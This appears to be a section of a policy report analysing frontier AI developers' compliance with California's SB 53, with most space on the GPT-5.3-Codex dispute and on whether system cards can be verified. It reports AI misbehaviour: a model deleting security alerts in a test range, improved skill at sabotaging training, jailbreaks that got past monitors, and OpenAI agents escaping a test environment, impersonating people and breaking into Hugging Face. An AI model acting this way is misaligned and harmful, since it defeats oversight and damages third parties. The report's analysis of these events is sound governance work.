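On 12 February 2026, six weeks after the law took effect, Google released a major upgrade to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, the clearest test of the modification rule so far. According to Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think* (2026), subscribers to its AI Ultra plan could use the new version in the Gemini app, and researchers, engineers and businesses could ask for early access through the API.

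The upgraded Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning with symbols, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, so the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. Gallagher reports that a spokesperson said Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro model and that the model's existing evaluations applied. When the Midas Project followed up, Google said that it had also run further safety evaluations and that these showed the launch was safe.

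A week after the upgrade, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that the upgraded Deep Think had been running on a new model. If so, paying customers had used an unannounced frontier model for seven days while Google cited the previous model's evaluations.

The dates, the scores and Google's two replies are established, but the identity of the underlying model is an inference that contradicts Google's first reply. The timing makes the inference plausible, since a company rarely finishes a new flagship within a week of upgrading the old one. The jump in the score also supports it, but less than it appears to, because the comparison is between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro, and some of the gain came from the extra computing that Deep Think uses for each answer. A comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would show more clearly how much the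 upgrade added.

*Gemini update adds a new reasoning tier*, a news item on the later release, describes the highest setting of Gemini 3.1 Pro as behaving like a lightweight version of Deep Think. That suggests the two shared some technology but doesn't show which came first, because Google could have developed a method for Deep Think and then built it into the new model.

Google's reply and the Midas Project's inference may also conflict less than they seem to. Google based Gemini 3.1 Pro on Gemini 3 Pro. If Deep Think ran on a further-trained version of Gemini 3 Pro, Google could loosely call that version Gemini 3 Pro, and the Midas Project could fairly call it a new model.

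SB 53's answer depends on which of these happened:

- **Google changed only how the mode used an unmodified Gemini 3 Pro.** It probably owed no new report. The compute threshold counts training alone, and nothing in the law treats extra computing per answer as a modification of the model.
- **Google trained Gemini 3 Pro further.** It probably owed a report on 12 February, since an improvement of this size would be hard to call insubstantial unless most of it came from the extra computing.
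- **Google used an early version of Gemini 3.1 Pro.** It owed a report on 12 February, and the card came a week late.

The limited API access doesn't change this, because Ultra subscribers were ordinary customers, even if Google could argue that businesses with early access were mainly evaluating the mode.

Google's second reply may answer a complaint that it broke its own framework, because the framework required evaluations and Google said it had done some. But the reply doesn't settle whether Google complied with SB 53, which requires a public summary by the time of deployment. Google also didn't say whether the additional evaluations covered catastrophic risks or ordinary matters such as offensive content. They may have been the tests it reported a week later, since it focused its frontier safety tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro on Deep Think mode.

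The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, which Google published for an earlier version of the mode, was a separate document that described the evaluation method. A similar card in February, naming the underlying model and the results Google relied on, would have left little to dispute.

### Models released to selected partners

A release can also trigger the duty before the public has access to the model. SB 53 counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless that access is primarily for developing or evaluating the model. The law sets no minimum number of users. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* describes the trigger as making a model "available to a third party".

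Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview clearly required a report, despite its name. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to launch partners for defensive security work. It then gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan and secure their own systems and open-source code. Some of them presumably also sent Anthropic feedback on the model, but their main purpose was to find and fix flaws in software. This work counts as use, so Anthropic owed the report by the day the first partner began it.

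Anthropic published a system card for the model in April, although most of its readers couldn't use the model. Anthropic probably didn't need to publish a second report when it gave the 40 organisations access, because SB 53 requires one only for a new or modified model.

| Limited release | Who had access | What the developer published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade through the API, February | Researchers, engineers and businesses, on request | No new card apparent until Gemini 3.1 Pro's a week later |
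| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Glasswing partners, then more than 40 other organisations | System card in April |
| Claude Mythos 5, June | A small number of vetted partners | Joint card with Fable 5, dated 9 June |
| GPT-5.6 preview | A small group of trusted partners | System card for the preview |
| Gemini 4 Argon, 30 September | A small group of cybersecurity partners | Model card dated 13 October |

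The date of the Argon card is that of its latest update, so Google may have published an earlier version.

The exception for evaluation is reasonable, since outside testers need access to a model before the developer can report their findings. But one organisation can both test a model and use it. A bank might spend a week checking whether a model finds real flaws in its software, decide that it does, and then run it on all its software. The bank's access would be the same throughout, but the developer would owe a report once use became the main purpose, and only the bank and the developer would know when that happened.

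## The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, Codex, and published the model's system card. Within five days, the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking the new law, mainly because of a note near the end of the card. This was the first public allegation that a release document had revealed a breach of SB 53. OpenAI denied the allegation, and no authority has publicly settled the question.

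SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their own safety frameworks, and The Midas Project argued that the card showed OpenAI had not done so. The group did not complain that the card was late or too short.

### What OpenAI disclosed in the card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first that the company has treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out, because the model was the first to pass all three of the company's cyber tests. On the day of release, Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had less cautiously called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

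The model's clearest advance was on OpenAI's Cyber Range, where it solved 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one, it set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alert system and deleted the alerts. OpenAI had not meant this to be possible and fixed the flaw. Irregular's results were more mixed. The model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out multistage attacks.

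OpenAI activated several safeguards against misuse of the model. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran a two-stage monitor over conversations, tracked suspicious accounts and required heavy users of risky functions to verify their identity. OpenAI reported that hired testers found six jailbreaks that got past the monitor on every sample prompt, and that the UK's AI Security Institute developed another in about 10 hours.

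The dispute concerns a different set of safeguards, which protect against misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions). A misaligned model with strong hacking skills might sabotage OpenAI's research or copy itself out of the company's systems. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it could not stop harm as it happened. OpenAI wrote that the monitoring therefore fell short of what "would be adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", referring to the internal document in which it explains why its protections are good enough.

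In the note that followed, OpenAI said it had "recently realized" that its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous and could suggest that High cyber capability always required misalignment safeguards for internal use. It said it had meant to require them only when that capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had such autonomy, and promised to clarify the wording in future versions.

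### What the framework said

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) was almost certainly the company's framework under SB 53 at the time. Four passages bear on the dispute:

| Passage | What it provides | Whose reading it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment", for "large-scale internal deployment" | The critics' |
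| Description of the risk, in the same row | A model could compromise OpenAI's oversight "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" | OpenAI's |
| Entry on long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if the model is High in any tracked category | The critics' |
| Appendix on misaligned models | Lack of autonomy is one of the claims OpenAI can use to show that its safeguards are sufficient | The critics' |

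OpenAI took the phrase "in conjunction with" from the description of the risk. Its argument has some force. If a risk arises only when two abilities occur together, it makes sense to require the safeguard against it only then. The framework also calls the listed safeguards "guidelines" and tells OpenAI to start from the plausible ways in which harm could happen.

However, the misuse safeguards in that row apply to external deployment, and the misalignment safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI could easily have added autonomy to either condition but did not. OpenAI's reading also makes the cyber requirement largely redundant, because the separate entry on autonomy already calls for a misalignment report when an autonomous model is High in any category.

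The appendix is probably the critics' best evidence, since it allows OpenAI to cite a lack of autonomy in a Safeguards Report, supported by evaluations which "show the model cannot act autonomously". On this reading, a model that can't act alone may need no further protection, but OpenAI first has to demonstrate that it can't. In the card, OpenAI instead treated the apparent lack of autonomy as a reason the requirement did not apply.

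Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety group Encode, read the documents and wrote, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, looked into the case and reached the same conclusion, according to Gallagher. Mowshowitz agreed in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* and added that the unconditional rule was the better policy.

The critics may be overstating how clear the text is. Zach Stein-Perlman's commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written when this version came out in April 2025, summarised the rule as the critics later did but added "probably". So a careful reader with no stake in the later dispute found the critics' reading more natural but still had some doubt.

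### Whether the model had long-range autonomy

OpenAI's position depends on its being right about the model as well as the framework's wording. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, including deceiving people when the attack requires it.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities". OpenAI based this on proxy evaluations, which measure something related to long-range autonomy, and on the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

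Neither kind of evidence is very strong. OpenAI admitted in the card that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy. It named only one proxy, TerminalBench, which is a set of command-line tasks. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0, compared with 64% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 65.4% for Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI didn't say what score would have worried it. The Safety Advisory Group may have seen much more than the public, but its agreement is not an independent check, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members and makes the final decisions.

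The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks alone. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for treating the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, and thought it should have applied the same caution to autonomy. When the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown called Anthropic's reasons for releasing Claude Opus 4.6 ad hoc, Calvin asked in reply why the criticism did not apply "with at least equal force" to OpenAI's decision on autonomy.

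The rest of the published evidence is mixed:

- **Signs of autonomy.** The US government's testing centre found that the model was still producing new results on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI itself wrote that the Cyber Range results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
- **Signs against it.** The model failed every CyScenarioBench challenge and the hardest tests of evading defences. During Irregular's tests it sometimes asked for hints or gave up, against instructions, and the testers had to restart it.

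OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) also promoted the model's skill at "long-running tasks", and critics gave much weight to this kind of marketing. It is weak evidence, because a model can spend a day improving a program for a user and still be unable to run an attack on its own. The CyScenarioBench result probably supports OpenAI's position better than anything in the company's reply.

The harder problem for OpenAI is that its two conclusions overlap. OpenAI says in the card that it cannot rule out that the model automates cyber operations from end to end against reasonably hardened targets. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to complete roughly this kind of operation without human direction. If OpenAI couldn't rule out the first capability, it is difficult to see how it could confidently rule out the second. The definitions differ slightly, because an attack that depends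 on deceiving people needs skills that these cyber tests may not cover.

Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception and sabotage, raised a further doubt. When told to sabotage another model's training, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex, and beat human experts. Apollo warned that such gains may reduce confidence in safety arguments "that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI's argument about autonomy is one of those arguments. Apollo also noted that its tasks were short and did not show whether the model could hide sabotage under realistic monitoring.

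### Publishing a report and following the framework

SB 53 treats publishing a report and following the framework as separate duties, and the allegation looks different under each of them.

OpenAI published its transparency report on time, as a system card that came out on the day of the model's release. The card covered the model's risk assessments, their results, the outside testers and OpenAI's safeguards. Like many of these documents, it has no section on supported languages and no contact details for the public, but the Midas Project's case did not depend on these omissions.

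It is more debatable whether OpenAI adequately summarised the steps it took under its framework. It described the misuse safeguards at length and was open about the limits of its internal monitoring. SB 53 requires a developer to summarise the steps it took "to fulfil" its framework but does not separately require it to list the steps it skipped, so an honest account of incomplete work could be enough. The Midas Project could answer that a summary of how OpenAI fulfilled the framework is incomplete if OpenAI left a mandatory step unfulfilled. OpenAI seems to have the stronger case.

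OpenAI is in a weaker position on the central question of whether it followed the framework. Its defence works only if the misalignment safeguards are required only for models with autonomy and this model lacked it. If the critics are right about the wording, OpenAI needed those safeguards regardless of autonomy, and it had already conceded that its monitoring would not be adequate for a report on internal risks.

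OpenAI could also have argued that its internal use was too small to count as "large-scale", but it does not appear to have done so. The argument would have been awkward, because OpenAI said its Codex team had used early versions of the model to debug the model's own training. An honest misreading would not be a complete defence either, since the good-faith exception covers only statements, but a court might still set a smaller penalty in that case.

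The claim that OpenAI misled the public is the weakest part of the case. Gallagher points out that OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that it was "activating the associated safeguards", while the qualification appears only on page 29. Someone who read only the introduction would have assumed all the required safeguards were in place. But OpenAI disclosed the gap in the same document, along with its reasons and the limits of its tests. A court could fairly conclude that OpenAI's reading was wrong but that OpenAI stated its position in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

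| Question under SB 53 | Likely answer | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI publish a transparency report? | Yes | The card's date and contents |
| Did it summarise the steps taken under the framework? | Probably, but disputed | Whether a summary must account for skipped steps |
| Did it follow the framework? | Disputed, and the critics have the stronger case | The wording, then the model's autonomy |
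| Did it make a misleading statement? | Probably not, but disputed | Whether the note on page 29 corrects the introduction |

Mowshowitz found it uncomfortable that the law would be punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them. A company with a vaguer framework could have released the same model with the same safeguards and faced no complaint. If OpenAI had left out the note, outsiders would have had much less evidence.

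Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". He argued that a company can change its plan instead of breaking it. OpenAI had time to do this, since it had predicted in November 2025 that its models would soon reach the High level in cybersecurity. It could have avoided most of the dispute by publishing a clearer rule, with a short justification, before GPT-5.3-Codex was ready. Critics would probably have accused OpenAI of weakening its framework, but doing so does not breach SB 53.

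### The state's response and later events

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including those on AI transparency and safety, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. It has not announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex, and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI in November arose from a later incident. The office may have investigated privately or decided that other cases mattered more, so its silence doesn't show that it accepted OpenAI's explanation.

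OpenAI's switch to the Frontier Governance Framework in May should not affect the February case, which depends on whether OpenAI followed the framework in force when it used and released the model. The switch does make the same legal argument harder to repeat, because promises found only in the older policy may no longer be enforceable.

The dispute over autonomy came back in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Johnston told Nolan that the models clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now" (*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, 2026). OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about its risk levels but promised a technical report after its review.

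The break-in is little evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February, because both models involved were newer and more capable. But it made the February defence very hard to use again. Even on OpenAI's reading, a model with High cyber capability needs misalignment safeguards if it can work alone for days.

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, including by extending it to the monitoring of models during development. OpenAI has also changed its own monitoring since February, when, by its own account, it could detect dangerous activity by GPT-5.3-Codex only afterwards. The company says it now monitors all uses of GPT-6 Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation, and can interrupt such activity.

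## How far the reports can be checked and enforced

Anyone can check whether a developer published a transparency report and whether it contains the seven basic facts. Checking whether the risk summaries are true is much harder, because many of the tests behind them require model versions the public can't use. SB 53 doesn't give any agency the job of approving reports. The Attorney General can sue over a false or missing report, but has to find the problem first.

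| Item | Can an outsider check it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts and date of publication | Usually | Revised documents that replace the original |
| Training compute above 10^26 operations | Rarely | Developers keep the figures secret |
| Assessments promised in the framework | Partly | Vague promises and missing earlier versions |
| Scores on public benchmarks | Sometimes | Special settings and the cost of computing |
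| Dangerous abilities with safeguards off | Only chosen testers can | The public can't get that version |
| Findings of outside testers | If the tester publishes its own account | Many appear only in the developer's words |
| Risk left after safeguards | No | The rating is the developer's judgement |

### Results that outsiders can't reproduce

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises a review by the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute. Michael Riegler and five colleagues compared Anthropic's June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. They assessed how open the documents were and how much of them an outsider could verify, but didn't test the models.

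The reviewers found that outsiders can't independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary evaluation methods. Others need very large computing budgets, or settings that Anthropic doesn't offer through its public API. The reviewers found similar practices across the industry. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes test material.

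Developers could easily remove some of these obstacles. Anthropic, for instance, could publish more of its testing software and state the exact settings used for each score. Other obstacles will remain, because few universities can pay for the largest runs and no developer should release a version of its model to the public with the biology safeguards off. Publishing the questions in a weapons test would also let later models score well by memorising the answers.

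Outsiders who can't repeat a test depend on the developer to find its own mistakes. For example, Anthropic found and corrected an error in Claude Mythos Preview's result on the model-training task, but readers of the original card had no way to spot it.

For a while, outsiders couldn't repeat even the simple tests, because a US export-control order had led Anthropic to shut down both models worldwide. The shutdown was in effect when Simula published its summary.

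The reviewers also identified a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without explicit notice to users. There may be good security reasons for this, but it makes independent testing harder. Researchers who get a lower score than Anthropic reported can't tell whether the published score was too high or the safeguard lowered theirs.

The reviewers' other main complaint is that Anthropic's June card disclosed declines in safety too quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. In the card, Anthropic reports that AISI found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research tasks. The model and its safeguards also became worse at blocking prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads), and the model handled self-harm risks less well. The reviewers found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation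 for GPT-5.5.

The complaint seems fair, although the ratio means little on its own, since a sevenfold rise could be from 1% to 7% or from 10% to 70%. SB 53 probably doesn't help much, because most problems with prompt injection and self-harm fall outside its definition of catastrophic risk. A company that publishes the bad result in the same document also has a decent defence against a charge of misleading the public.

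### Comparing a card with its framework

Outsiders can check more by comparing a system card with the developer's frontier AI framework. To do this properly, they need the version that applied on the day of release. They also need to know what changed from the previous version, or they may miss that the developer removed a promise.

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often developers tell readers about such changes. Zhu gathered 43 framework texts from 12 developers and traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions. For each material change, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn about it.

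Developers left 64% of material changes to their commitments unannounced under a strict standard, and 30% under a lenient standard that gives credit for at least mentioning the commitment or its general type. Of the changes that Zhu traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Developers left 70% of the weakenings unannounced, compared with 52% of the strengthenings.

These figures are less precise than they look. Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding, Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually, and no second person coded the material independently. Zhu repeated the AI coding three times and got similar results, but runs of the same model may share the same mistakes. When a commitment became stronger in one way and weaker in another, Zhu's rules counted it as weakened, which raises the 75% figure. Even by the lenient figure, a reader who relies on developers' announcements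 will miss a lot.

The changelog for Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, for example, lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Zhu found that Anthropic had withdrawn the first three from the site that hosts the framework. Anyone who wants to compare the June card for Claude Fable 5 with the framework in force that month needs a saved copy.

Anthropic has published a marked-up comparison with every revision of its voluntary policy since version 2.2, so readers can see each changed word. xAI gave no account of the changes in four revisions of its framework, though SB 53's duty to justify changes didn't yet exist for the earlier ones.

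Zhu wants publication laws to require a list of every change. SB 53 requires only a justification, so a company can explain why it revised its framework without disclosing most of the changes. A rule requiring a list of changes would also suit system cards, which developers revise after release under the same title. An archive of old versions would help at least as much, because readers could compare the versions themselves.

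### Redactions and short summaries

SB 53's rule that developers must describe their redactions is less useful than it appears, because the law requires only summaries of the risk assessments. A developer can leave a number out of a summary without redacting anything, so it would not have to describe the omission.

SB 53 doesn't specify when leaving out information counts as a redaction rather than a brief summary. Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, gave an AI research score but not the alert threshold. Only if that omission was a redaction did Google have to describe what it removed and why, as far as security allowed.

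Some developers explain what they leave out, as Anthropic did with its private measures of research speed and OpenAI with its Safeguards Report on GPT-6 Astra. Readers learn from these statements, much as they would from a redaction notice, that more evidence exists and why they can't see it. A reader who sees only a short summary can't tell whether the developer held something back or never ran the test.

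### Who checks compliance

The Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology have duties under SB 53, as does the Attorney General, but neither agency approves transparency reports. The law also protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations to the authorities. An employee may be the only person outside management who knows that a company skipped a test it claims to have run.

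In practice, outsiders have been the first to check the documents, by reading them, as the Midas Project did with the GPT-5.3-Codex card. This works well when a company admits an awkward problem, but poorly when its report is vague or leaves the problem out.

The Attorney General's office can go further, because it can demand documents that the public never sees. When it served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in September, it said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California's laws (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the law firm Jenner & Block in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. The office will need such staff because, for example, it can't decide whether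 a company's summary of a biology test is misleading without understanding the test.

Other laws besides SB 53 also apply to a false report. Cooley's *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (2026), another law firm's analysis, warns that if a company's published safety statements conflict with its securities filings, investor presentations or advertising, it could face claims under securities, fraud or consumer protection law as well as the AI statutes. For example, a company might tell investors that its new model can work alone for days, then argue in the system card that the model isn't autonomous enough to require stronger safeguards. Even if both claims were true, lawyers would question the apparent conflict.

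### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC over the July attack on Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attack involved about 700 AI agents and lasted roughly two and a half days. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

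California's suit against OpenAI relies on older and more general laws than SB 53. The cover of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) also describes the suit as an Unfair Competition Law case and doesn't mention SB 53.

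*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, divides the unfair competition claim into three parts. The state alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance, acted fraudulently, and acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. The fraud allegation covers both OpenAI's public statements about safety and its agents' use of impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials.

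None of these three parts requires the state to prove a breach of SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support a claim. But the case is not, on its face, an SB 53 enforcement action, and a win for the state wouldn't necessarily settle what a transparency report must contain.

The case also doesn't appear to centre on release documents. In the introduction to the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office challenges OpenAI's assurances that it monitors its models well and tests them in secure environments, but names no system card. The models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental versions, and SB 53 requires reports only on models that a company deploys. System cards could still become evidence, because they describe how OpenAI monitors agents inside the company.

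The timing of the incident probably explains much of the state's choice of which law to sue under. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the attack fell outside the existing rules on disclosure and enforcement. But the complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its internal policies. If any of those policies were part of its published framework, the state might have had an SB 53 claim as well.

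The older laws give the state different remedies. The state is asking a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return any money it obtained improperly and give up profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. At that rate, 400 proven violations by one defendant would total $1 million, the maximum penalty for a single violation of SB 53.

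According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. Xinhua reports that it had publicly disclosed only 27. The state says it still lacks detailed information about all of them, because OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

OpenAI disputes that it has been secretive. Its spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem and was working constructively with the Attorney General's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also said the suit singled out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

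No court has tested these allegations. The gap between 80 and 27 shows how little a system card may reveal about a company's record, but it doesn't prove that any card was false, because SB 53 doesn't require developers to list testing incidents in their release reports. An ordinary reader has almost no chance of getting the full list if even an office with subpoena powers struggles to get it.

Four days before the state sued, several nonprofits filed a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Their filing, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), also relies on the Unfair Competition Law. Private groups can't seek the SB 53 penalty, so an organisation that finds a false statement in a system card has to persuade the Attorney General to act or find another law to sue under.

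### Whether SB 53 requires enough

*Trust but Verify* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2026; lead writer Scott Singer) makes the fullest case for the law's approach. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad methods, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 tries to avoid both problems by requiring companies to publish evidence that lawmakers can use later. Companies design their own risk management because they have most of the expertise, and the government checks their claims.

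The flexibility has already been useful. If the legislature had written Anthropic's automated AI research tasks into the statute in 2025, every large developer might still be running tests that had become too easy for Anthropic's models by June.

Supporters can also point to Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A large developer that published its report on a frontier model this late would now be breaking the law, so the state could seek a penalty without showing that the company had promised a report.

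Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project accepts that SB 53 creates duties but thinks it demands very little. He told Fortune that a company basically has to adopt "a voluntary safety plan" of its choice and be honest about it. If he is right, developers have an incentive to promise as little as possible.

Supporters could reply that even a weak promise is better than one a company can drop without telling anyone, and that public comparison encourages companies to do more. Most large developers publish far more than the required summaries, which is some evidence for the second point. However, many did so before SB 53, and Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon may be due more to European rules than to Californian ones.

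The two sides disagree less than they seem to about minimum content. A law that names particular tests would soon become outdated, as supporters fear. But a law could instead require developers to state the threshold for each test, rate the risk that remains after safeguards, and say how long outside testers had access to the model, all of which would still make sense after the tests changed. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 included something close to the requirement about outside testers, so legislators knew how to write such a rule.

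Verification is more disputed. The Carnegie paper says the approach "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". For release reports, this is more an aim than current practice. The Attorney General can investigate a suspicious claim, but nobody routinely checks ordinary ones, and the legislature removed the annual audits that would have done so. Supporters reasonably answer that there were few qualified AI auditors in 2025, though that argument will weaken as the profession grows.

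Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of its writers, is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Another writer, Michael Chen, joined the California Office of Emergency Services. They worked on the report before these moves, and the range of employers makes a bias toward any one company unlikely. But they may all be more inclined than an outsider to think the system can work.

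### Proposals to change the law

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to extend it to frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor those models for potential serious incidents. OpenAI also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls. Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI laboratory to ask for changes to the law.

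The proposal would cover the period when the Hugging Face attack happened, but OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly. The definition would include conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems and gained administrator-level access. An attack like that involves no third party, so it might not count, even though it could be an early sign that a company is losing control of its models.

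OpenAI's request could make transparency reports easier to check if the state used the new monitoring records to test companies' claims, though it wouldn't directly add anything to the reports. For example, a developer whose system card described its agents as well controlled would find that claim harder to defend if its own logs recorded dozens of escapes. The public would benefit only if the state published some of this information or acted on it.

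In the Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues urge California to strengthen its system for evaluating models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also treat the level of detail in frontier AI frameworks as an open question for the state. The answer could affect release reports more than anything else on their list, because each report summarises assessments that the framework requires and can be vague if the framework is.

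Automated AI research would make the timing of the law's disclosures a bigger problem. A company could use an unreleased model to build its successor, then use that one to build the next, and publish nothing about any of them until it deployed one. Until then, the state would receive only periodic confidential summaries, and if progress became much faster, a model could be out of date before the state received a summary covering it.

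Laws in other states may also change the reports Californians read. According to the Carnegie report, SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Developers generally publish one system card per model for all users, so a stricter rule on release reports in any large state could improve the card for everyone. Companies could instead write a separate document for each government, which would make it harder to tell which document is supposed to satisfy which law, as has already happened with OpenAI's system cards and Model Reports.
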